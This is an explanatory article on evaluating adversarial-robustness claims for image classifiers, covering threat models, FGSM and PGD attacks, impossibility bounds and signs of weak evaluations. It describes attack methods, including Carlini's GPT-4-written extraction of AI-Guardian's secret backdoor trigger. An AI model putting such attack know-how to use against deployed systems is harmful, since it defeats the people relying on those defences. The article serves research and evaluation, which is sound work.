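# Warning signs in adversarial robustness papers that a defence will be broken

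## What does a robustness claim say, and when is a defence broken?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. In the best-studied cases, which come from image classification, the attacker computes a slight change to a picture's pixels that makes a network mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly, while a person sees the same picture. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013. Researchers have since published many defences, which are changes to a model, its training or the processing of its inputs that are meant to stop such attacks. Few have lasted, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, that most papers proposing a defence are "quickly shown to be incorrect".

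Papers proposing defences that were later broken often contained warning signs, such as a number that could not be right or an attack that behaved oddly. To spot these signs, a reader has to know what a robustness claim asserts and where its number comes from.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built a small network to name the handwritten digits in MNIST, a collection of grey images measuring 28 by 28 pixels. After ordinary training, the network names 99.2% of the test digits correctly. When the simplest of the standard attacks alters those digits, the network names only 6.4% correctly.

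### The threat model

A defence needs a threat model, a statement of what kind of attacker it is claimed to withstand, because no defence can resist everything. An attacker who may change an image without limit can turn a 7 into a perfect 0, and a network that then classifies it as a 0 is correct. Carlini and colleagues divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks.

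For the digit network, the attacker's goal might be to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as classifying a 7 as a 0 (a targeted attack). The attacker's knowledge can range from everything about the network, including its weights, to only its answers. The attacker's capability is how much of the image they may change.

Without these details nobody can test the claim. Suppose a paper says only that its network "resists adversarial examples", and a critic produces an altered 7 that the network gets wrong. If any alteration counts, the claim was already false, since a large enough alteration always works. If the authors can always reply that the alteration was too big, no experiment can refute the claim. Carlini and colleagues describe this as a problem of falsifiability, because a defence with no threat model is usually either impossible or trivial to refute.

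### The perturbation budget

For images, papers usually limit the attacker by choosing a measure of distance between pictures and setting a maximum distance. This maximum is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon). The most common measure is the max-norm, or ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change made to any single pixel. On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the usual budget is ε = 0.3.

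Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, shows what that allows. A black pixel may become as bright as 0.3 and a white one as dark as 0.7. The attacker may change every pixel at once, brightening some and darkening others, because the max-norm measures only the largest single change. Carlini alters a 7 in several ways that each use the full budget, and to a person every result is still plainly a 7. In one of them the 7 seems to be covered in random speckle, but he chose the speckle so that a simple classifier would label the digit a 0.

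Other threat models use other distances. The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changed, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance between two images treated as lists of numbers. A full claim can be short. On RobustML, a public list of defences, the entry for a defence called distillation gives the dataset (MNIST), the threat model (ℓ0, at most 112 pixels), the accuracy on ordinary images (99.51%) and the claimed result (an attacker changes the classifier's answer 0.45% of the time).

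Two accuracies follow from all this. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right whatever the attacker does within the budget. For *n* test images, with *xᵢ* the *i*-th image, *yᵢ* its true label and *f* the classifier:

$$\text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{x'\,:\,\|x'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y_i\right]$$

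The bracket equals 1 when the network answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The minimum is taken over every permitted version of the image, so the image scores 0 if the network gets even one version wrong. The unaltered image is one of these versions, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Carlini's example of a strong claim on MNIST is 95% accuracy under a max-norm attack with perturbation size 0.3. The figure in such a claim is almost never a measurement of the quantity in the formula, though it sounds like one.

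### How the standard attacks search

Nobody can compute that minimum by trying every possible image. Even if the attacker could only leave each of the 784 pixels alone or push it the full 0.3 in one direction, there would be 2⁷⁸⁴ candidate images, a number with 237 digits. Attacks therefore have to search, and most use the gradient to guide them.

Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that is high when the network gives little probability to the right answer. The training procedure computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes instead how the loss changes with each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, does this once. Wherever brightening a pixel would raise the loss, it brightens that pixel by the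 full ε, and elsewhere it darkens by the full ε:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right)$$

Here *L* is the loss and θ the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this crude step works because networks behave roughly linearly, summing pixels multiplied by weights. Moving one pixel by 0.3 changes such a sum very little, but moving all 784 pixels by 0.3, each in its harmful direction, can change it by as much as 235 times the average size of a weight.

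FGSM's weakness is that it looks at the gradient only at the starting image. The loss may curve, and a direction that was harmful there may be useless 0.3 away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

In the version that Mądry and colleagues used on the digit network, the search begins at a random point inside the budget. It computes the gradient there and moves every pixel by α = 0.01 in the direction that raises the loss. The projection, Π, then brings any pixel that has changed by more than 0.3 back to within 0.3 of its original value. The attack repeats these steps 40 times, computing a fresh gradient at each new position. A restart runs the search again from another random point, in case the first starting point led to a poor result.

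The same attack is used in adversarial training, the field's usual baseline defence. For each batch of training images, the procedure attacks the current network, replaces the images with the altered versions, and updates the weights on those using the correct labels. It looks for weights θ that minimise the average of the largest loss the attacker's perturbations can cause. Goodfellow and colleagues made the method computationally practical by using FGSM as the attack, and on one MNIST network it cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues found that at large budgets a network trained on FGSM examples learns to resist FGSM but shows no robustness against PGD, so they trained on PGD examples instead. Their digit network has an accuracy of 98.8% on clean images and 89.3% under the hardest attack they tried.

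FGSM and PGD both need the network's gradients, so they are white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the model completely. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, and may have to build a substitute network and hope that examples that fool it also fool the target. Carlini and colleagues advise authors to assume a white-box attacker. Security engineers have long refused to count on a design staying secret, and robustness against an attacker who knows everything implies robustness against one who knows less, but not the reverse. Mądry's group once kept a digit network secret and invited the public to attack it. The contest's scoreboard, *mnist challenge* (2017), lists a black-box entry from July that reduced the network's accuracy to 93.54% and another from September that reduced it to 92.76%. Both figures are higher than the 89.3% from the group's own white-box attack.

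### Why the reported number is a ceiling

An attack that fools the network on an image shows that the network is not robust on that image, since anyone can check that the altered image lies within 0.3 of the original and that the network gets it wrong. A failed attack is inconclusive, because there may be no adversarial example within that distance or the search may have missed one. The image counts as "robust" in a paper either way.

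Suppose a classifier correctly labels 1,000 unmodified test images. Attack A fools it on 300 of them, so a paper that used only A would report a robust accuracy of 70%. Attack B fools it on 250, so a paper that used only B would report 75%. But the attacks succeed on partly different images: both succeed on 130, only A on 170, and only B on 120. Together they fool the classifier on 420 images, so its robust accuracy is at most 58%. Both papers did their arithmetic correctly, yet both figures are too high by more than ten points. The true figure could be lower than 58%, because a third attack might succeed on some of the remaining 580 images.

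For this reason Carlini and colleagues ask authors to count an image as lost if any attack succeeds on it, instead of reporting only the best single attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built that rule into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The paper proposing one defence on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, had reported 66.9% accuracy under attack. The best of the four attacks left 29.10%, and all four together left 26.93%. Using a stronger attack therefore lowered the measured accuracy by nearly 38 points, and pooling the attacks lowered it by about two more. The example with attacks A and B exaggerates the effect of pooling to make the logic clear. The large errors in this literature come mostly from attacks that barely worked.

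The adversarially trained digit network shows the ceiling coming down in small steps. These are the results of Mądry and colleagues, all white-box at ε = 0.3, on one and the same network:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

The rows differed only in how much effort went into the search. Three years later, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a version of this network with a reported robust accuracy of 89.62% and measured 88.50%.

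Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) formalised the argument in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They compare the true adversarial risk, which is the average loss under the worst permitted change, with the risk measured using a particular attack. The measured risk can never exceed the true risk, and they call the gap the model's obscurity to that attack. A sample of test images gives an unbiased estimate of clean accuracy, and a bigger sample gives a better one. But a bigger sample doesn't correct for a weak attack, because the attack can underestimate the worst-case loss on an image but never overestimate it. The gap can be large. For a defence called PixelDefend, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 75% under the kind of attack used in the original paper and less than 10% under a stronger one.

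Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and a mathematical proof can add a lower bound. Croce and Hein tested one MNIST network with a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and their attacks brought it down to 93.96%, so the true value lies within a range of 0.64 points. The reported figure, 96.38%, was above that range. Such proofs mostly work only for networks designed with the proof in mind. Other networks have only an upper bound, which further attacks can still lower. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, lists a 2024 model called MeanSparse at 72.08% under the standard attacks and at 68.94% after a further attack that used a workaround for components with unhelpful gradients.

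### What counts as a break

A defence is broken when someone demonstrates, within its own threat model, that its robustness is far below what its authors claimed. A small overestimate is not enough, because almost every reported number is too high. Croce and Hein got below the reported accuracy for 48 of the 49 non-randomised models they tested. Those 48 include the digit network, which lost only about one point and is not considered broken. Another MNIST defence in the same test fell from a reported 64.25% to 0.00%, which is clearly a break.

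A defence can be broken without its accuracy under attack falling to zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) defeated thirteen published defences with attacks designed against each one. It says the aim was to show that the original evaluations had overstated robustness, not to reduce accuracy to zero. No agreed threshold separates a break from a correction, and some cases fall in between. In Croce and Hein's test, the accuracy of one CIFAR-10 defence under attack dropped from 55.0% to 43.48%. The defence kept much of its robustness, but ordinary adversarial training scored 44.04% in the same test, so the advantage the paper had claimed was gone.

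To break a defence, an attack must stay inside the stated threat model, because the claim covers nothing else. If a paper claims robustness to ℓ2 changes of at most 1.5, fooling the model with a small max-norm change that exceeds this ℓ2 limit is useful research but not a break, Carlini and colleagues write. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* reports that the digit network from Mądry's group does worse than undefended networks when the attacker may change a few pixels by any amount, and that it remains highly susceptible to ℓ2 changes. Neither finding contradicts the network's max-norm claim. The second does count against the group's remark, made more or less in passing, that the network keeps significant resistance to ℓ2 changes.

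The rule also applies to defenders. A threat model may limit what the attacker can change and know, but not how the attacker searches for adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues note that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. A defence that withstands 100 steps of PGD but not 1,000 has therefore failed.

### What a warning sign is evidence of

High reported accuracy under attack may mean that the defence is strong or that the attack was weak, as Uesato and colleagues point out. The warning signs in a paper suggest that the attack was weak and missed adversarial examples that exist. One possible cause is gradient masking, where the model's gradients mislead the attack.

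A flaw in the evaluation is only indirect evidence that the defence fails. Suppose a paper reports 95% accuracy under attack on MNIST at ε = 0.3, but a bug made the attack return every image unchanged. An undefended network would have scored 99.2% on the same test, so the 95% is not evidence for or against robustness. Most proposed defences fail, which is a good reason to expect this one to be broken too, but someone still has to demonstrate an attack that breaks it.

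Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences but do not claim that the underlying techniques are worthless. They allow that some version of these techniques may yet improve robustness, provided a strong evaluation backs it up. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on their checklist of good practice, and that some of the strongest defences known when they wrote, such as the adversarial training of Mądry's group, did not.

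## Which claims of robustness are impossible or too broad to be true?

A reader can refute some reported robust accuracies by hand, without running an attack. When the perturbation budget is large enough, no classifier can have high robust accuracy, so a paper that reports high accuracy at such a budget contains a mistake.

### The grey image

Suppose the budget on MNIST is ε = 0.5, so an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so the attacker can turn every image in the test set into the same plain grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5. The classifier has to give that picture some label. If it labels the picture "1", it is right about the images that used to be 1s and wrong about all the others.

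At ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every MNIST image into the same grey picture, so a classifier can do no better than always guessing the most common digit. That digit is 1, with 1,135 of the 10,000 test images, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 11.35%. Carlini rounds this to 10% because there are ten digits. Guessing at random doesn't help, because the expected score is then an average of the class shares, which can't be higher than the largest share. Hiding the weights or filtering the input doesn't help either, since the attacker needs no gradients or queries to make a grey picture.

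Carlini had already published this observation in two papers when IEEE S&P 2024, a leading computer security conference, accepted a defence called Sabre. Sabre's reported accuracy at this budget was over 60%.

### Swapping one digit for another

At ε = 1 the attacker can turn black into white and white into black, so any image can become any other. Suppose a classifier answers "3" to at least one picture and "7" to at least one other. The attacker replaces every digit that isn't a 3 with the first picture and every 3 with the second, and the classifier gets all 10,000 wrong. The same attack works with any two answers, so any classifier that gives at least two different answers has a robust accuracy of exactly 0% at ε = 1. Only a classifier that always answers "1" keeps the 11.35%. Raising ε above 1 doesn't help the attacker, because pixel values only range from 0 to 1.

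*AI-Guardian* (Zhu, Zhang and Chen, 2023), published at IEEE S&P, presented a defence with results in this region. It uses a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a network shows only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but here the defenders trained the network to label ordinary images correctly and to give a scrambled label when the trigger was present, so that a 7 might come out as a 2 and a 2 as a 5. The deployed system adds the secret trigger to every input and unscrambles the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the backdoor mostly overrides an adversarial perturbation. They reported that the average attack success rate fell from 97.3% to 3.2%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.9%. They acknowledged that the trigger has to stay secret and that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

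One of their plots, which Carlini reproduced in his 2024 post, shows attacks succeeding about 30% of the time at a distortion of 2.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Carlini's earlier paper, *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023), gives the distortion as 2.0 and the success rate as no more than 30%. The discrepancy hardly matters, since both distortions are far above 1.0, which already lets an attacker turn the image into any other. At a distortion of 1.0 on MNIST, one of the attacks, a self-tuning version of PGD, succeeded less than 10% of the time.

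Somebody who knew nothing about machine learning could have done far better by submitting a picture of a 3 in place of the 7. AI-Guardian classifies ordinary digits almost as accurately as an undefended network, so it would have output "3", and the attack would have succeeded nearly every time. The secret trigger gives no protection against this, because the 3 is an ordinary input of the kind the system is built to classify.

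According to Carlini, Zhu and colleagues also claimed that an attacker who overwrites the central 90% of an image succeeds less than 15% of the time. Carlini called this exceptionally unlikely but not mathematically impossible in 2023, then called it impossible in 2024. Which description is right depends on the dataset. If the outer strip of the images differed reliably between classes, a classifier could in principle identify the class from the strip alone. But almost all MNIST digits lie entirely inside the central 90%, surrounded only by background. Overwriting the centre of those images amounts to replacing the whole image, so "impossible" is the right description.

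Carlini separately showed that AI-Guardian fails at an ordinary budget, ε = 0.25, using attack code written entirely by GPT-4. He kept to the original threat model, in which the attacker has the underlying network and can query the defended system but doesn't know the trigger or the scrambling. The trigger completely covers some pixels, so changing those pixels in the input doesn't affect the system's output. Carlini could therefore locate the trigger by querying a black image and then changing one pixel at a time, which takes 785 queries on MNIST. He then worked out the scrambling by checking which wrong label was easiest to reach from each class, and found the trigger's pattern by gradient descent.

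Each of these steps worked every time on 100 networks that Carlini trained himself. On the official models, the attack produced the wrong label he chose 92% of the time, and accuracy fell to 0%. Carlini reports that Zhu and colleagues, who had given him their code, acknowledged that the attack works. He writes that he picked this defence partly because it was "obviously insecure", and he gives the impossible numbers as one reason for calling it that.

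### Pairs of images that cannot both be robust

The grey picture and the swap are both examples of a more general argument. If two images have different labels and no pixel differs between them by more than 2ε, their pixel-by-pixel average lies within ε of both, so an attacker may turn either image into that average. The classifier can give the average only one label, so it fails on at least one of the two originals.

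To turn this into a bound, look through the *n* test images for pairs that have different labels and lie within 2ε of each other, using no image twice. Each pair costs the classifier at least one image. If there are *m* such pairs, then

$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;1-\frac{m}{n}$$

With 300 pairs among 1,000 images, for example, no classifier can score above 70%.

Larger groups of images give a tighter bound than pairs. Under the max-norm, if every two images in a group are within 2ε of each other, then the image whose pixels are each halfway between the highest and lowest values in the group is within ε of them all. A classifier gives that image only one label, so it can be robustly correct only on the members of the group with that label. At ε = 0.5 the entire test set forms such a group, with the grey image in the middle, so the limit on robust accuracy is 11.35%, whereas pairs alone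 would give a limit of about 50%.

The budget at which the bound starts to apply depends on how close together the classes lie. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured this for four image collections by searching for the closest two training images with different labels. The collections were MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a reduced version of ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). The last column below is half the measured distance, which is the budget at which the first pair appears.

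| Dataset | Typical ε according to Yang and colleagues | Smallest distance between classes | ε at which pairing begins to bite |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which is the 0.031 in the table. The argument applies only if two images are within 0.063 of each other, and the closest two are more than three times as far apart. Distances between test and training images were slightly larger in all four datasets. Yang and colleagues excluded a few faulty images from these figures. SVHN, for instance, contained one picture twice with different labels, and they dropped three of its 73,257 training examples.

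They also proved a converse. If every two classes are at least 2*r* apart, some classifier has perfect accuracy under any change up to *r*. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest member, and a change of size *r* cannot move an image closer to another class than to its own. Yang and colleagues point out that the proof concerns the full distribution of images, while the measurements cover only the images in the collection. They cite other work that used optimal transport, a method for finding the best match between two distributions, to compute the lowest error any classifier could have on the data, which was zero at typical budgets.

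These hard limits don't rule out the accuracies that most papers report. An accuracy of 95% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 would be astonishing, but it is geometrically possible. So is high accuracy on MNIST, even at its usual ε of 0.3. This check is useful only when a paper's plots extend to much larger ε.

### When the change alters the true label

A robustness claim can make no sense even when the data don't rule it out. Robust accuracy compares every answer with the label of the original image. If the perturbation budget lets an attacker redraw a 3 so that everyone reads it as a 5, a classifier is marked wrong for answering "5" and right for still answering "3".

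Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such changes on MNIST. For each of 100 test digits, a program found the nearest training image of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to build a changed digit within the perturbation limit. One of the researchers also changed 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the changed digits, mixed with ordinary ones. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

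At ε = 0.3, the program changed the label of 21% of its digits, and 26% of the hand-made versions succeeded. At ε = 0.4, the success rates were 37% for the program and 88% for the hand-made versions. By comparison, all the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 ordinary digits.

Tramèr and colleagues call these pictures invariance-based adversarial examples, because the true label changes while the model's answer stays the same. They tested them on a model with a mathematical proof of at least 87% robust accuracy at ε = 0.4. On the program's 100 examples, the model gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would suggest, but its answer matched the human evaluators' label only 63% of the time. On the hand-made examples, it matched 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but a reader who sees "87% robust accuracy" would not expect the model to keep answering "3" when the picture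 has plainly become a 5.

If the human evaluators were the classifier, the hand-made changes at ε = 0.4 would count as successful attacks 88% of the time, so the evaluators' robust accuracy on those digits would be about 12%. A model that scores 87% at this budget keeps the original label on many images that people would label differently.

It also means that a very high score at a large budget can come either from a weak attack or from a model that really is that insensitive. Tramèr and colleagues trace this insensitivity to the tidiness of MNIST, whose digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. The in-between pictures never occur in the test set, so a model loses no test accuracy by getting them wrong. For example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether an MNIST image is an 8, and it survives changes of 0.4, although it has little to do with what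 makes a digit an 8. The score is misleading in both cases, but if the model really is insensitive, ordinary attacks may not break it.

The evidence is limited because the comparison between models at ε = 0.3 uses only the 20 or so digits from the program that changed label at that budget. On those digits, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. Still, training against larger perturbations consistently made models worse on these examples. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved robustness to perturbations this large.

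For natural photographs, they could only point to scattered findings by others. Changes of 25/255 can reliably fool people on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255 can make an ImageNet cat look like the print on a shower curtain. They name two papers that aimed for robustness on CIFAR-10 at 32/255, where changes can move an image towards another class. That size is also slightly above the threshold of about 27/255 at which the pairing argument first applies. The usual 8/255 is well below all of these. On MNIST, though, the standard 0.3 is already large enough to change what some digits are, which matters when a paper reports 95% robust accuracy at that size.

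### Defences that may refuse to answer

Many defences try to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) defines such a detector as robust on an image if it classifies the unaltered image correctly and, for every permitted change to the image, either gives the right label or rejects the input. Rejecting an unaltered image counts as an error, because otherwise a detector could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

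Under this definition, the grey-image limit may not hold for a detector, because rejecting the plain grey picture doesn't count as a wrong answer. A claim of 98% at ε = 0.5 is therefore impossible for an ordinary classifier but not obviously impossible for a detector. Grosse and colleagues in effect made that claim in 2017 for one of the first MNIST detectors.

Adding a detector doesn't make a classifier robust at ε = 1, because the attacker can replace a 7 with a genuine 3, which the detector can't reject without also rejecting honest users' 3s. If the defence accepts and correctly classifies even one 3 and one 7, its robust accuracy is 0%, since the attacker can replace any input with whichever of those two images has a different label.

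For budgets in between, the pairing argument still works, but only for images that are closer together. The attacker can no longer rely on the halfway picture, which the detector may reject, and has to go all the way from one ordinary image to another. The two images therefore have to lie within ε of each other, where 2ε was enough before. So a detector can withstand at most twice the budget that a classifier can, and Tramèr proved that this factor of two holds in general.

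His proof builds a classifier out of a detector. Suppose the detector is robust on an image *x* at distance ε, and an attacker has moved *x* by at most ε/2 to produce a new image. The classifier first runs the detector on the new image and outputs any label it gives. If the detector rejects the new image, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an image that the detector accepts, and outputs the detector's label for that image. The search always succeeds, because the original *x* is within range and the detector accepts it. In either case the classifier's label is correct, because it comes from an image at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*, and the detector never gives a wrong label within that distance.

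This classifier is impractical because nobody can search all those images in a reasonable time, but it is useful for checking claims. Tramèr gives the example of a detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. By his theorem, that implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, when the best classifier trained without extra data then had about 79%. Many readers would find the detector claim believable, since detection sounds easier than classification.

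He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers much more robust than the best that existed. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% for their detector on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes of up to 2.9, while the best classifier had 30% at half that distance. Raghuram and colleagues claimed at least 74% for theirs on MNIST at an ℓ2 distance of 8.9. This is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class, so the plain swap defeats their detector. They had even tested it against attacks designed for it, whereas most of the others had only been shown to detect a fixed set of attacks.

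An implausible implication does not strictly show that the claim is false. The classifier in the proof has unlimited computing time, and perhaps that would make very robust classifiers possible. Tramèr doubts it. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but lacks accuracy on new ones, which suggests a shortage of data more than of computation. The construction also uses its extra time only when classifying, after the detector has been trained.

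Results from defences with proven robustness, which a weak attack cannot inflate, give the theorem some support. One such detector had a proven robust accuracy of 37% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best comparable classifier had 39% at 4/255. When both budgets were doubled, the figures were 32% and 33%. These results are about what the theorem would predict if detection were no easier than classification at half the distance.

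The check can also miss a bad defence. One of the two detectors that passed, by Roth and colleagues, claimed 66% at 8/255, where classifiers already managed 79% at half that distance. Carlini cites it as an example when he writes that most defences at top conferences are soon broken. Tramèr's figures for the best classifiers also date from 2022 at the latest, so anyone who uses the check now has to look up current ones.

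### Broad claims that someone can test

Defenders should not stick to small budgets just to make their claims more credible, because small budgets describe real attackers poorly. Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that people who want to fool a deployed system are seldom confined to tiny changes of an existing image. Somebody who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, put a border round it or take a different picture. Carlini and colleagues cite this work and agree that the small-norm threat model is highly limited. They note that in malware detection the size of the change may not matter, so long as the altered program still does its damage and escapes detection.

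They still defend small norms, for two reasons. The limit is precise, so different groups can measure the same thing. And a defence that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom, so the small-norm test is worth passing even though passing it proves little about the real world. Tramèr and colleagues are more pessimistic and suggest that pursuing robustness within such distances may be futile as a route to robustness in general. This problem is hard to fix by choosing a better distance measure. If some measure always placed images with the same meaning closer together than images with different meanings, one could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour, so finding that measure is as hard as solving the whole recognition task.

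The alternative is to let people decide what counts. Brown, Carlini and colleagues proposed a contest that does this in 2018, called Unrestricted Adversarial Examples. Defenders submit a model that tells birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure. Attackers may submit any image that human judges find an unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle, and it doesn't have to stay close to an original. The model has to do well on ordinary pictures without abstaining too often, and it must not make a single confident mistake on the attackers' images.

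That claim is far broader than any in the AI-Guardian plots, but it is coherent because the contest's judges label the image that the model actually receives. The impossibility arguments above all depend on scoring the altered image by the original's label. In the contest, a grey rectangle doesn't count because it is neither a bird nor a bicycle, and if an attacker replaces a bird with a bicycle, the correct label becomes "bicycle". This evaluation needs human judges, who are slower and more expensive than a distance formula.

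A broad claim is testable when an outsider can determine, without asking the defenders, whether an input was allowed, what the right answer to it was, and whether the result refutes the claim. "Robust to any perturbation" is untestable because nobody has said what the right answer is after a large enough perturbation. A claim that depends on a secret can be just as hard to test. Carlini complains that AI-Guardian's description never defines the set of possible triggers and only suggests that users try different patterns. If someone extracts one trigger, the defenders can always reply that a better one would have resisted the attack.

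## Which patterns in the results show that the attack was not working?

The grey-image argument doesn't apply at ordinary budgets, but a reader can still compare a paper's numbers with one another. Most papers report several attacks on the same model, some with more freedom than others. An attacker with more freedom can always do what a more restricted attacker did, so if both search perfectly, the model's accuracy can't be higher under the freer attack.

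In symbols, let *S* be the set of altered images that one attacker may use, and let *T* be a larger set that contains all of *S*. For any classifier *f* and any image with true label *y*,

$$\min_{x'\in T}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y\right]\;\le\;\min_{x'\in S}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y\right]$$

because adding candidates cannot raise a minimum. Real attacks don't search perfectly, so published results can violate this inequality. When they do, the attack with more freedom missed adversarial examples that a more limited attack found. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, list five such patterns, and Carlini and colleagues recommend similar checks to anyone who tests a defence.

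### Comparing each attack with a weaker one

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under attack should never exceed clean accuracy. If it does, the attack has turned some wrong answers into right ones. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found an attack that sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes because it pushed each image away from the predicted label rather than from the true one.

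A many-step attack such as PGD should beat the single-step FGSM, because a many-step attacker could also choose the image that FGSM produces. If PGD leaves a higher accuracy than FGSM, Athalye and colleagues suspect that the search got stuck at a local optimum. The settings can also be at fault. For example, ten steps of size 0.01 move a pixel at most 0.1 from its starting point, which leaves much of a budget of 0.3 unused. PGD doesn't pass through FGSM's image, so a gap of a fraction of a percentage point may only mean poor tuning. Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting the loss at every step for a single image. If the loss doesn't move mostly in the attacker's favour, a smaller step may help.

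Raising ε can't reduce the success of an ideal attacker, since every change allowed at ε is also allowed at 2ε. Athalye and colleagues expect a much larger ε to bring much more success. This is reasonable for real models but not logically necessary, because a model could have no adversarial examples at the distances in between. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks classifiers trained on voting data, reports a self-tuning version of PGD whose success did not rise steadily with ε. On two other networks, the gradients were exactly zero. The models were often so confident that their output was exactly 1 for one class and 0 for the other, and the study attributes the problem to limited floating-point precision.

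A white-box attacker can run any black-box attack, so if a black-box attack does better, the white-box attack was weaker than it could have been. The same is true if random noise does better, since it uses no knowledge of the model. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying a few hundred thousand random changes on each of about a hundred images. They also recommend comparing attacks image by image, because a white-box gradient attack can have the higher average success rate and still miss dozens of images on which the black-box attack succeeds. The comparison is less useful for defences that add randomness, because black-box attacks also do badly against them. Both attacks may then fail even though the white-box attack does better on average.

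An attacker who can change an image without limit can replace a 7 with a 3, so an unbounded attack should succeed every time. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a plot of accuracy against ε, the maximum allowed change, extended until accuracy reaches zero. If the curve levels off at 20%, the attack is failing on a fifth of the images even though successful changes to them exist.

If an attack's success rate keeps rising when the number of steps doubles, the shorter search stopped too early and the reported accuracy is too high. The rise isn't a contradiction, because a longer search should do at least as well. Its size matters, since the digit network of Mądry and colleagues also lost a little accuracy to longer searches. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, though they know of cases that needed a million.

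*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) plots the step at which each image first fools the model, which is more informative for this check. In a 20-step PGD attack, adversarially trained models had similar average loss curves, but the steps at which images first fooled them clearly differed. On one model, images first succeeded at scattered steps throughout the attack, while on another, many still had not succeeded after all 20. If many images first fool the model in the last few steps, the attack probably needs more steps. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the attack worked, because an attack whose gradients are all zero also stops improving immediately.

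### A results table that contradicts itself

Suppose a paper proposes a defence and reports these (invented) results, all on the same model and test images:

| Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 92% |
| FGSM at ε | 61% |
| PGD at ε | 68% |
| Black-box attack at ε | 47% |
| PGD at 2ε | 70% |

FGSM lowers the model's accuracy by 31 points, so the model's gradients are of some use to an attacker. PGD should lower it at least as much, but accuracy is seven points higher under PGD than under FGSM. Either PGD's search gets stuck after a promising first step or its settings were badly chosen, and the table alone doesn't show which.

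The black-box result is stronger evidence against the defence. An attack that used only the model's outputs fooled the model on 21% more of the test images than PGD did with full access to the model. Those additional adversarial examples lie within ε, but PGD failed to find them.

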